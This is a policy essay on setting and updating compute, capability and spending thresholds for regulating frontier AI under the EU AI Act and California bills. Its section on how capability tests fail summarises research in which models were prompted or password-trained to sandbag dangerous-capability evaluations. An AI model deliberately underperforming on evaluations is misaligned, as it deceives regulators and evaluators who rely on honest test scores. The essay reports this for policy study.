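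The record up to 2025 supports them. Training compute for frontier models has grown four- to five-fold a year, a figure Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also cite. At that rate, a company that trained a model with 10^25 operations one year would use 4 to 5 × 10^25 the next. If it had used the efficiency gain to reduce compute instead, it would have used about 3.7 × 10^24.

Spending has kept growing since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums include the cost of serving customers, so individual training runs may not have grown as fast. If most of the new compute went into deployment, as in one of Ord's scenarios, a company could stay at the frontier while its training runs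 barely grew.

The argument also applies only to the leading companies. A company that trains a huge model may sell a distilled one that is far below the threshold, as with the Llama 4 family. Other developers benefit from better algorithms without matching the leaders' budgets. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations falls to 10^25 in about 28 months (15 to 48 months given their confidence interval). After that, another developer could train an equally capable model without having to notify the Commission under the current threshold.

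## Thresholds based on a model's capabilities or on its developer

If a developer matches an older model's capabilities with a tenth of the computation, the new model can fall below a compute threshold that covers the older one. A legislature can still cover the new model by basing thresholds on its capabilities or on the company that developed it. The AI Act already refers to capabilities and California's SB 53 to a company's revenue, but both laws still rely mainly on compute.

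### The capability routes in the AI Act

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers a model with "high impact capabilities", which someone has to evaluate with suitable tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Point (b) covers a model that the Commission decides has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The 10^25 compute threshold appears only in the next paragraph, as a reason to presume that point (a) applies. On paper, then, the Act defines the class by a model's capabilities or impact and treats compute as evidence of capabilities.

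The European Commission describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and an unchanged model could meet it in January and miss it in December. Point (b) requires equivalence to this standard, so it moves too, and neither point sets a fixed level of danger.

The European Commission also applies the duty to notify more narrowly than the text reads. Its *Article 52* page describes a duty that covers every model that meets point (a), with no exception for models below 10^25 operations. Read literally, that includes a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations that matches the best models on tests. Yet the Commission has told providers below the threshold that it does not expect them to notify it, or to follow the safety and security rules, unless it has designated their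 model. A company that follows this guidance faces little risk of enforcement by the Commission. Caputo predicted something like this in January 2025. He thought the compute threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives an office with few staff a definite cutoff.

A capable model below the threshold can then be covered only if the Commission designates it, and the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, for which the Commission may substitute estimates of cost, time or energy. It also lists the kinds of input and output, evaluations of the model's capabilities (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users. Under the Act, a model is presumed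 to have a high impact through its reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The annex doesn't say how to weigh its criteria. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "overall assessment". For an efficient model such as DeepSeek-R1, compute would count against designation and test results in favour of it, and the Commission would have to explain why one outweighed the other. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. It also gave reach, scalability and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps) as ways in which a model below the threshold might pose systemic risk.

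A model's reach has little to do with its ability. A mediocre model that thousands of businesses depend on could do widespread damage if it failed, and neither a compute count nor an ability test would identify it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a separate study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines this criterion. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a program like MegaSyn, which only designs molecules, however dangerous its output.

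The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. According to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members. The AI Office (the Commission department that enforces these rules) then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes.

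A provider can ask for reassessment six months after a designation if it has detailed new reasons. Since the standard compares a model with those at the frontier, it might be reason enough that competitors have released better models.

The Commission could have trouble gathering the evidence. According to the institute, it can evaluate a model either to check that a provider is complying with the Act when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk in a model already in the systemic-risk class. A provider below the threshold could object that its model is not in that class and that it has no safety duties to comply with. The Commission can still test any model that the public can buy or download, but it would find it harder to test one that a company supplies to a few customers under contract.

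### No known designation, and no list

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's pages don't show that it has published a list or designated any model. Its page on Article 52 links to the guidelines for providers but not to a list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a scientific adviser, but names no designated model. The Commission might have designated one confidentially, but that would be hard to reconcile with its duty to publish the list.

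It has had the legal power since August 2025, when the chapter on general-purpose models began to apply, but it had less practical means of using it. The scientific panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogues with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for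 supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it does enough training. If it cannot find out the original model's training compute, the threshold depends on whether the original posed systemic risk. Because the list is missing, a small firm may not know which of two thresholds applies to it, and one is a hundred times the other.

### Writing a capability threshold

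Suppose a legislature wants to cover any model that can break into a company's computer network without human help. "Can break into a network" is too vague to enforce, since some networks have almost no defences. The drafter could describe a test network with a set number of machines, current security updates and someone watching for intruders. Success could then be defined as taking control of a particular machine. Testers would have to keep the details secret and replace the network from time to time, or developers could train their models on it.

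The statute must then specify a score and a number of attempts. Suppose a model meets the threshold by succeeding in at least half of them. With ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% will meet the threshold about 37% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 60% will miss it about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, the 40% model will meet it only about 3% of the time. Half may also be the wrong measure, because an intruder needs to get in only once. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50.

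Testers can get very different scores from the same model, so the law also has to specify how thorough the testing must be. Testers need a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the tools a real attacker would have, a minimum amount of computation for each attempt, and perhaps permission to fine-tune. If the law requires only "reasonable" testing, a developer that prefers a low score can easily get one by testing less thoroughly.

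Developers know their models best, but they have an interest in the results of the tests. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and how independent outside evaluators should be, and published the outcome as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that companies still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would expose such choices without dictating them. A statute that attaches legal consequences to the score would have to go further and set the stopping rule itself, for example by requiring testers to continue until the model succeeds or the budget runs out.

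The EU's standard is harder to turn into a test than the network example, because it concerns general ability. To say that a model matches "the most advanced models", a regulator has to choose the tests, how to combine them, and which models count as the most advanced. An average over many subjects would leave out a model like phi-4, which did best in science and mathematics, while a rule based on a model's best subject would include it. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* appears in the Joint Research Centre's collection of outside studies, whose editors warn that the field has no clear scientific consensus yet and that the proposals are not the Commission's position.

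AI companies have set capability thresholds for themselves in safety frameworks, which list the precautions they will take once a model reaches a given level. The table paraphrases two levels from the versions that three companies published in 2025. Companies can revise their frameworks at any time, so a drafter should check the latest version before borrowing from it.

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
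|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "High": gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | "High": worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them | AI R&D-4: could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
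| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | CBRN uplift 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Acceleration level 1: people have used the model to speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate |

These levels describe the danger much better than a threshold of 10^26 operations does. Unlike the EU's standard, they also name abilities that stay dangerous after more advanced models appear. But none of them specifies a score. Each company chooses the tests and judges whether the results meet the level. That can work inside a company whose staff want to apply the policy in good faith, but in a statute, lawyers on both sides would dispute what counts as "meaningful help." Google DeepMind's acceleration level has another drawback for a legislature, because a model reaches it only after the effect has happened. Anthropic's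 research level depends on a job at Anthropic, which an outside examiner would find very hard to simulate.

### The equivalence clause in SB 1047

The 16 May 2024 draft of SB 1047 was an attempt to set a capability threshold without specifying a test or a score. In the clause Pistillo and Villalobos quote, a model was covered if it was trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison would rely on benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models.

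This drafting was clever because the law would still cover a model if a better algorithm let it reach the same performance with a smaller training run. It also dealt with timing, since a developer can form a reasonable expectation of a model's performance before training starts.

However, no known model had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so there was no actual model to compare with. Plant breeders who have to show equivalence can examine conventional plants, but a developer in California would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to estimate how a hypothetical model would have scored, then compare its own unfinished model with that estimate.

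The clause would also have covered more companies every year. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured, a model trained at the end of 2026 would need only about 8 × 10^24 operations to match one trained with 10^26 in the middle of 2024, which is below even the EU's threshold. Somebody worried about a fixed level of ability would want the clause to work this way, but it would have brought start-ups steadily closer to being covered by a law meant for frontier developers.

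Distilled models might still have escaped the clause, because its test was whether the amount of compute was "sufficiently large" to produce the expected performance. A company that distilled a strong model with very little compute could have argued that the performance came from the teacher model and that no one would expect it from so little compute.

Legislators probably dropped the clause to give companies certainty and to protect start-ups, though this is an inference from the wording that replaced it. In the final bill, a covered model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have updated the compute figures. A company can check the compute and cost conditions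 against its own records, and the cost floor would have protected small developers permanently.

The abandoned clause was worth having because it would have covered cheaper models that performed as well as expensive ones. The final bill did not apply to a developer who could reach the same performance for $50 million. When the governor vetoed the bill, he asked whether a threshold should be based on cost and computation at all, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks". The clause would not have satisfied him, because it measured general performance rather than risk, but it came closer than the final bill to what he wanted.

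A drafter who wants to revive the idea should name an existing model as the reference and require its developer to keep a working copy. Testers could then run the reference model and the new one on whatever benchmark is in use at the time, instead of guessing what a 2024 model would have scored on a test written in 2028.

### How capability tests fail

Test results come only once training is well under way. By then a thief could steal the model, or the company's own staff could be using it. Tests of partly trained versions and forecasts from smaller models give some warning, though forecasts are least reliable for the abilities that legislators tend to worry about. A law based only on test results would lack the early notification that the compute threshold provides.

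Testing can also stop too early. Someone who tested GPT-4o in mid-2024 and certified it as below a threshold of 60% on GPQA Diamond would have been right about that version. A few months later o1, which probably has the same base model, scored well above the threshold. Outsiders can also make a system more capable. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, mentions AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Other researchers combined it with a decades-old theorem-proving method and raised the score to 27, above the level of human gold medallists.

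The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model helps a little, because a company cannot restart the process by renaming an improved version, but somebody still has to decide when to test again.

A capability test is also reliable only if the model tries to do well. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide an ability from anyone who lacked a password. The experiments show that a low score can hide a real ability, and that a developer wanting to stay under a legal threshold could produce one deliberately. They do not show that a model would underperform unprompted, because the researchers made the models do so. Evaluators can reduce the risk of a misleading score by fine-tuning the model on the task, which often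 recovers a hidden ability, but only if the law gives them enough access.

Benchmarks also lose their value over time. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that this had happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that developers had long used to compare models' programming. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault inflates scores and the second lowers them, so a regulator could not have fixed a legal threshold just by changing the required score. A legislature would have had to amend any statute that named the benchmark. Article 51 avoids this problem by letting the Commission supplement benchmarks and indicators itself.

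These problems may sound like those of defining an embryo by its potential, but AI regulators can have capabilities tested directly. Nobody is allowed to put a human embryo model in a womb to see what happens, whereas a tester can ask an AI model to write the program or break into the practice network, and a success shows that it can. A failure is as uninformative as it is in biology, because an AI model that fails with one set of tools might succeed with another.

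Some AI abilities are also too dangerous to test directly. Evaluators will not help a novice make a pathogen to see whether a model makes the difference. They instead use written questions or harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, much as Rivron and colleagues would rely on animal models. In those cases, a capability threshold still depends on a proxy, usually one that is harder to check than compute.

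A model's failure on a capability test is weak evidence that it lacks the capability, so the law should say who bears the burden of proof. The EU sensibly places it on providers of models above its threshold, who are covered unless they produce convincing evidence that their model lacks the relevant capabilities. Nobody could apply that rule to every small model, so the law first needs a filter that is easy to apply.

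### Regulating the developer

Some of these difficulties come from regulating individual models. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, concede that they ran into the limits of a "model-focused" approach. Companies now update their models so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, while the boundaries of a company are usually easier to identify.

SB 53 considers a developer's size only if the developer already meets the compute test. Such a developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test therefore exempts smaller developers from the extra duties, but it cannot bring in a developer that the compute test missed.

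Revenue is easy to audit, and companies seldom want to reduce it, but it is a weak indicator of their research. A laboratory with rich investors can spend billions of dollars before it sells anything, and the test would classify it as small. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company could also release its most advanced model months before the extra duties begin.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a threshold based on a developer's spending instead. Their law would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year, such as $1 billion. Those companies would have duties covering their activities as a whole, whichever models they were training.

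Ball had already made part of the case in his 2024 essay. Developers want to use less compute because it costs money, so a compute threshold rewards them for something they would do anyway. Bank regulation, he noted, depends on a firm's size, and companies don't generally try to become smaller. The argument works well for revenue but is weaker for research spending, which is also a cost. A company that learned to do the same research for half the money would move down towards the spending threshold, just as a more efficient developer moves down towards the compute threshold of 10^25. Total spending is still the steadier measure, because leading companies tend to put what they save on one project into the next, and a single cheap training run would not exempt a company from the law.

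A law of this kind would cover things that model thresholds miss. It would apply to both a large company's distilled model and its teacher, so nobody would have to divide the computation between them. It would cover research methods, which a rival could steal and use to build a powerful model with less compute. It could also cover a model that the company uses only internally. Under the AI Act, internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or when it affects people's rights there. A model used purely for research might meet neither condition, but a duty on the company would not depend on whether the model counted as placed on the market.

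In 2024 Ball also argued that a compute threshold raised to keep pace with the frontier would cover only the largest companies, that these already took safety seriously, and that smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. The same objection applies to his later proposal for a $1 billion spending threshold. This is a defect if legislators want to keep a particular dangerous ability under control, because they will lose track of it as soon as it becomes cheap to develop. But the biggest spenders are the right group to cover if the law is meant to help outsiders learn early what the most advanced laboratories are doing.

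The most obvious gap in a threshold based on a developer's spending is that it could easily leave out small firms with capable models. Cohere is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, but according to Ball's essay, by early 2024 it had released an openly available model that outperformed the original GPT-4 from a year earlier with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

A developer might also avoid a threshold by moving a risky project into a separate company, or its researchers might leave and found one, taking their knowledge with them. Counting affiliates, as SB 53 does, covers subsidiaries and companies under common control, but not a start-up in which the old employer holds only a minority stake or none. A drafter could extend the duties to anyone who receives a model from a covered company, but that would again raise the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. A company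 could also reduce the spending that counts towards a threshold by booking its data centres as general infrastructure or renting computing power from a partner at a favourable price, so the statute has to define research spending as carefully as the EU's guidelines define training compute.

Openly released models are the hardest case for thresholds based on the developer. Ball describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI used an automated selection process to merge open models into one that beat each of its components on benchmarks, with very little additional computation. Anybody can try the same with thousands of models that are free to download. Someone who creates a dangerous model this way may have no revenue, research budget or company, so a legislature that wants to cover such models has to define them by what they can do.

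## How to update a compute threshold

Capability tests and spending limits have not yet replaced compute thresholds in law, so somebody has to keep the thresholds up to date. Whether a threshold should go down or up depends on its purpose. If a legislature wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold, because developers need less compute each year to reach that ability. The leading companies also use more compute each year, so a legislature that wants to cover only the leading models has to raise it.

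### Three years from 10^25

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the 10^25 threshold is now three years old. Suppose that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, which is within the range of published estimates. To cover the same abilities as in 2023, the threshold would now have to be:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

Suppose also that the largest training runs have grown 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues give for notable models between 2018 and 2024. To cover only models as close to the front as in 2023, the threshold would have to be:

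10^25 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9.1 × 10^26

The second number is about 2,500 times the first. Both rates are assumptions, and small differences between rates add up quickly over three years.

| Assumptions | Efficiency gain per year | Threshold for a fixed capability | Growth of largest runs per year | Threshold for the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2-fold | 8 × 10^25 |
| Middle | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.5-fold | 9.1 × 10^26 |
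| Fast | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 5-fold | 1.3 × 10^27 |

On the fast assumption, the threshold for a fixed capability is already below 10^23, the amount of compute the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model. At a threefold yearly gain, the threshold would fall to that level in a little over four years. With a threshold that low, the law would presume that practically every general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

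A falling threshold also brings in old models that have not improved. A model trained with 10^24 operations in 2023 was well below the threshold then, but it would be above a threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 today. Erben and colleagues mention that a condition on the development date could keep such models out, though they think it would complicate the law considerably. The simplest version would judge each model by the threshold in force when its training began.

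A rising threshold needs no separate correction for efficiency as long as the leading companies use the better methods too. If every company gets three times as much out of each operation, their ranking by compute stays the same. The ranking becomes misleading when a smaller company finds a better method first and keeps it to itself.

A model's danger can also change while its capability stays the same. Erben and colleagues point out that a risky model may become less dangerous as people build defences against it, sometimes with the help of other AI models. For example, a model that finds security flaws does less harm once software companies have used similar models to fix them. A legislature that wants its threshold to track a fixed level of danger might therefore lower it more slowly than efficiency gains alone suggest, but nobody has measured how much defences reduce the danger each year.

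The AI Act mostly implies that its thresholds should rise over time. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the thresholds so that they "reflect the state of the art". The same sentence gives two examples of developments that might require a change. Algorithmic improvements are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise one, since it lets more companies afford a large training run.

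### The advice to raise the number to 10^26

In their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year. They expected the lower threshold to cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and they doubted that the regulator could evaluate them all thoroughly. They accepted that the higher threshold would miss some models, because the Commission can still designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. If advanced abilities spread to models trained with less compute, they would rely on other regulatory tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

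The study's figure of 10^26 fits the calculation above. At 4.5-fold growth a year, 10^25 in December 2023 becomes 10^26 about 18 months later, in mid-2025, when work on the study ended. But the same growth since then gives roughly 9 × 10^26. If the Commission followed this advice and adopted 10^26 now, the threshold would already be a year and a half out of date by the study's own reasoning.

The concern about capacity is well founded. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP a year earlier, so the unit had about one person per model even by that older count.

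However, a shortage of evaluators is a reason to evaluate fewer models, not to exempt the other providers from all duties. A company can protect its model from theft and report serious incidents even if the AI Office never tests the model. The EU could keep these duties at the lower threshold and let the AI Office choose which models to examine.

The argument also depends heavily on designation, a power the Commission does not appear to have used. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold and still designated nobody, the provider of a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would in practice have no safety duties under the Act.

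Erben and colleagues describe two developments that would undermine their advice. Companies might stop training larger base models and instead improve their existing ones through cheap post-training. Capabilities would then rise while compute hardly increased, and a much lower threshold would cover many more models without singling out the most capable. They saw no sign of this in 2025. They worried more that efficiency might start to improve faster than training runs grow, which could force regulators to lower the threshold. Regulators might notice this late, because breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and experiments at the scale of the largest models are too expensive.

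### Who changes the number, and when

A new statute has the most democratic authority but usually takes the longest. According to PoliticsHome, Parliament has updated Britain's embryo research Act only once in 35 years, and that update came five years after the Lords' ruling on cloned embryos. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold left unchanged for five years would be about 1,800 times too low for a law aimed at the leading models.

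California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply to it. The recommendations will make it obvious when the threshold is out of date, but the legislature can ignore them, and the definitions won't change unless it passes a bill.

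In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a measure that Parliament and the Council have authorised it to make on a specific point. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, restates the procedure. Either institution can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to make these acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

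This is quick by legislative standards. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they grow by nearly half in three months and roughly double in six, so the Commission could allow for the delay when it picked a number. Article 51's weakness is that it sets no date. The Commission must act "when necessary", and it judges for itself when that is.

Fixed review dates would remedy this. Under the twice-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend, the regulator would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and the evidence on efficiency. It would then set the threshold to suit the end of the coming period, when the largest training runs will probably be about twice as big as they are now. Since a training run usually takes two to six months, Erben and colleagues also want regulators to publish a non-binding forecast of future thresholds,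 so that a company doesn't start a run under one rule and finish it under another.

If reviews follow a fixed schedule, companies can time a training run or its disclosure to suit the next one, and a breakthrough may come the week after a review ends. Erben and colleagues suggest an emergency procedure for sudden advances and a minimum period between ordinary changes. In the EU, the objection period would also make twice-yearly changes difficult. A delegated act that followed a January review might still be pending in July, when the next review was due. Reviewing the threshold twice a year makes sense for gathering evidence, but the threshold could probably change only about once a year.

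Elsewhere, the study leans towards a permanent expert body that assesses the threshold continuously. Its staff would build up knowledge that an occasional committee would not, and could react faster, but companies would have less warning of changes.

A legislature could also write a formula into the law, leaving less to judgement. One version sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If a company then announced a run of 4 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover models trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations, including the company's own. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so a single company could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A formula based on the long-term trend across many models, which Erben and colleagues also suggest,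 would be much harder for one company to move.

Another formula would divide the threshold each year by an official estimate of the efficiency gain. This suits a law about a fixed capability, but the estimates are too uncertain to use automatically. The widest recent interval runs from 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so after one year a threshold of 10^25 could become 5 × 10^24 or 2.7 × 10^23, depending on which end an official preferred. Any company whose model fell between the two would have good grounds to sue. Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of regulators funding their own experiments to measure how much particular improvements contribute. That might narrow the range at modest scales, but probably not at the scale of the largest models.

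A formula seems more useful as a default. The law could raise the threshold by a set factor on a set date each year unless the regulator published reasons for choosing a different number. The threshold would then stay roughly current even if the regulator did nothing, whereas Article 51 keeps the number from 2023 until the Commission changes it.

Whoever changes the number also has to decide what happens to existing models. If the EU's threshold rose to 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which falls between the old number and the new one. For an openly released model this hardly affects security, since anyone can already download it. But the provider of a closed model trained with the same amount of compute might stop guarding the parameters, even though they would still be just as useful to a thief. A drafter could let the evaluation duties lapse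 but keep the security duties for as long as the provider keeps the parameters private.

Other rules may depend on the same threshold. One is the Commission's one-third rule for companies that modify a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, such a company would become a provider only after using 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the current threshold for a whole model.

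### What the EU has done so far

*EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that France wanted the threshold updated by 2 August, when the chapter on general-purpose models would start to apply. The threshold was not updated by that date. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) said that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that the Commission planned to brief national governments in September. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision.

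Judging by the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and put the criteria for systemic risk among its lower priorities. This order is awkward because if the threshold rises, the Commission will have to rely more on designating individual models, and it needs those criteria to do so.

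Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months.

Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they adopted the Digital Omnibus in July, but they left Article 51 as it was. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and required that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect six days after these amendments did, with the threshold still at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then.

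Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the power to update the threshold, and it has been able to use that power since August 2024. The delay is due less to procedure than to the lack of a deadline, and perhaps to the difficulty of saying openly whether the threshold is meant to track the frontier or a level of danger. There were some reasons to wait. A stable threshold made it easier for companies to prepare for enforcement, and a provider above it can try to rebut the presumption, which spares some older models one at a time.

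### From 14 days to 30

The 14-day rule went unchanged for much longer and faced serious pressure to change only once laboratories could nearly reach the limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands then recommended 28 days, according to the law firm Bristows, and the British regulator, the HFEA, has also recommended an extension. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished a long review and proposed a maximum of 30 days.

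Under the proposal, Parliament would set a maximum of 30 days in law. A laboratory that wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for its project, and the HFEA would make that limit an enforceable condition of the licence. For example, a team that wanted to watch the neural tube begin to close, at about day 22, might get a limit of 24 days. It could not then continue to day 30, even if another project were allowed to.

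The Council chose 30 days to give researchers more scope to study how the neural tube closes and how organs begin to form. It hopes the research will lead to more successful IVF and fewer miscarriages. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that scientists have to study the stages at which congenital conditions, stillbirth and miscarriage arise. She also defended the review's consultation, which included a citizens' summit of 110 people.

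Anna Smajdor, the ethicist who had noted how little the old limit restrained anyone, was unconvinced. She pointed out that the public heard about the benefits from scientists, who have the most to gain from the change. She wondered whether the 14-day rule had ever been a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, the law professor Henry Greely (2022) gives a different reason for a similar limit. He would allow research in roughly the first four or five weeks after fertilisation, because miscarried or aborted embryos of that age are very hard to obtain, while researchers have other sources for later stages. A limit chosen this way would not have to move each time laboratories learned to keep embryos alive for longer, though it assumes that a lack of alternatives justifies the research.

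### A stable line or a revised one

A fixed limit is easy to learn and hard to lobby against. Laboratories have known for decades that they must stop growing embryos at 14 days, and the public could see that scientists had accepted a limit. If Parliament extends the limit soon after it starts to constrain research, people may reasonably expect another request when somebody can grow an embryo to day 30. The argument for extending it is that a limit should have a reason, and the committee that chose 14 days admitted that other numbers were defensible. If research on the third and fourth weeks could prevent miscarriages, keeping the old limit harms people who had no part in the original compromise.

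These arguments apply less well to compute. An embryo forms its primitive streak at about the same age now as it did in 1984, so an unchanged 14-day limit still stops research at the same stage. But each year, an unchanged threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, and the models just below it become more capable. Somebody who values a bright line for its predictability should therefore want a predictable method of setting the number, published in advance, more than a fixed number.

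Smajdor's suspicion of interested parties applies better to compute thresholds. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to help their own companies, though 10^25 is plainly too low for a law aimed at the most advanced models. Their motive is a good reason to require the regulator to state the threshold's purpose and publish its figures for growth and efficiency, so that an outsider can repeat the calculation and check the new number.

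A legislature could also keep some control by borrowing the Nuffield Council's combination of a statutory maximum and case-by-case decisions below it. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum threshold, and the regulator could move the threshold between them without new legislation. If the maximum were 100 times the minimum, a regulator that started at the minimum and raised the threshold in line with 4.5-fold yearly growth would reach the maximum in about three years. It would then have to go back to the legislature and explain why the threshold should keep rising.

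## Testing a draft AI threshold against the biological cases

A legislature that can keep its threshold current still has to decide what else to include in the definition. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that a threshold based on both compute and test results might work better than one based on either alone. The clause below combines the two to show drafters where such a combination fails.

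### An illustrative clause

This wording is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. The rest of the statute would set out the duties for a "covered model".

1. *Presumption.* The regulator shall treat a general-purpose AI model as a covered model if its counted computation exceeds 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows that the model does not meet the test in paragraph 3.
2. *Counting.* Counted computation means every operation, of any numerical type, that anyone performed to train the model, to train an earlier model whose parameters it contains, or to generate data for its training. Publishing the data does not reduce the count.
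3. *Equivalence.* A general-purpose AI model with counted computation above 10^23 operations is also a covered model if, in any subject on the regulator's list, it performs at least as well as the reference model does at its ordinary settings. Testers may spend up to $1,000 of computation on each task. The developer shall complete the tests before anyone outside the training team uses the model.
4. *Designation.* The regulator may designate any other AI model that poses a comparable danger, and may release a covered model that does not. Before designating a model, it shall give the developer its reasons and 21 days to reply. Until it decides, the developer shall keep the model secure and report serious incidents.
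5. *Review.* By 1 October each year, the regulator shall publish new figures, subjects and tests, or its reasons for keeping the old ones. If it misses the date, the figure in paragraph 1 falls by half.

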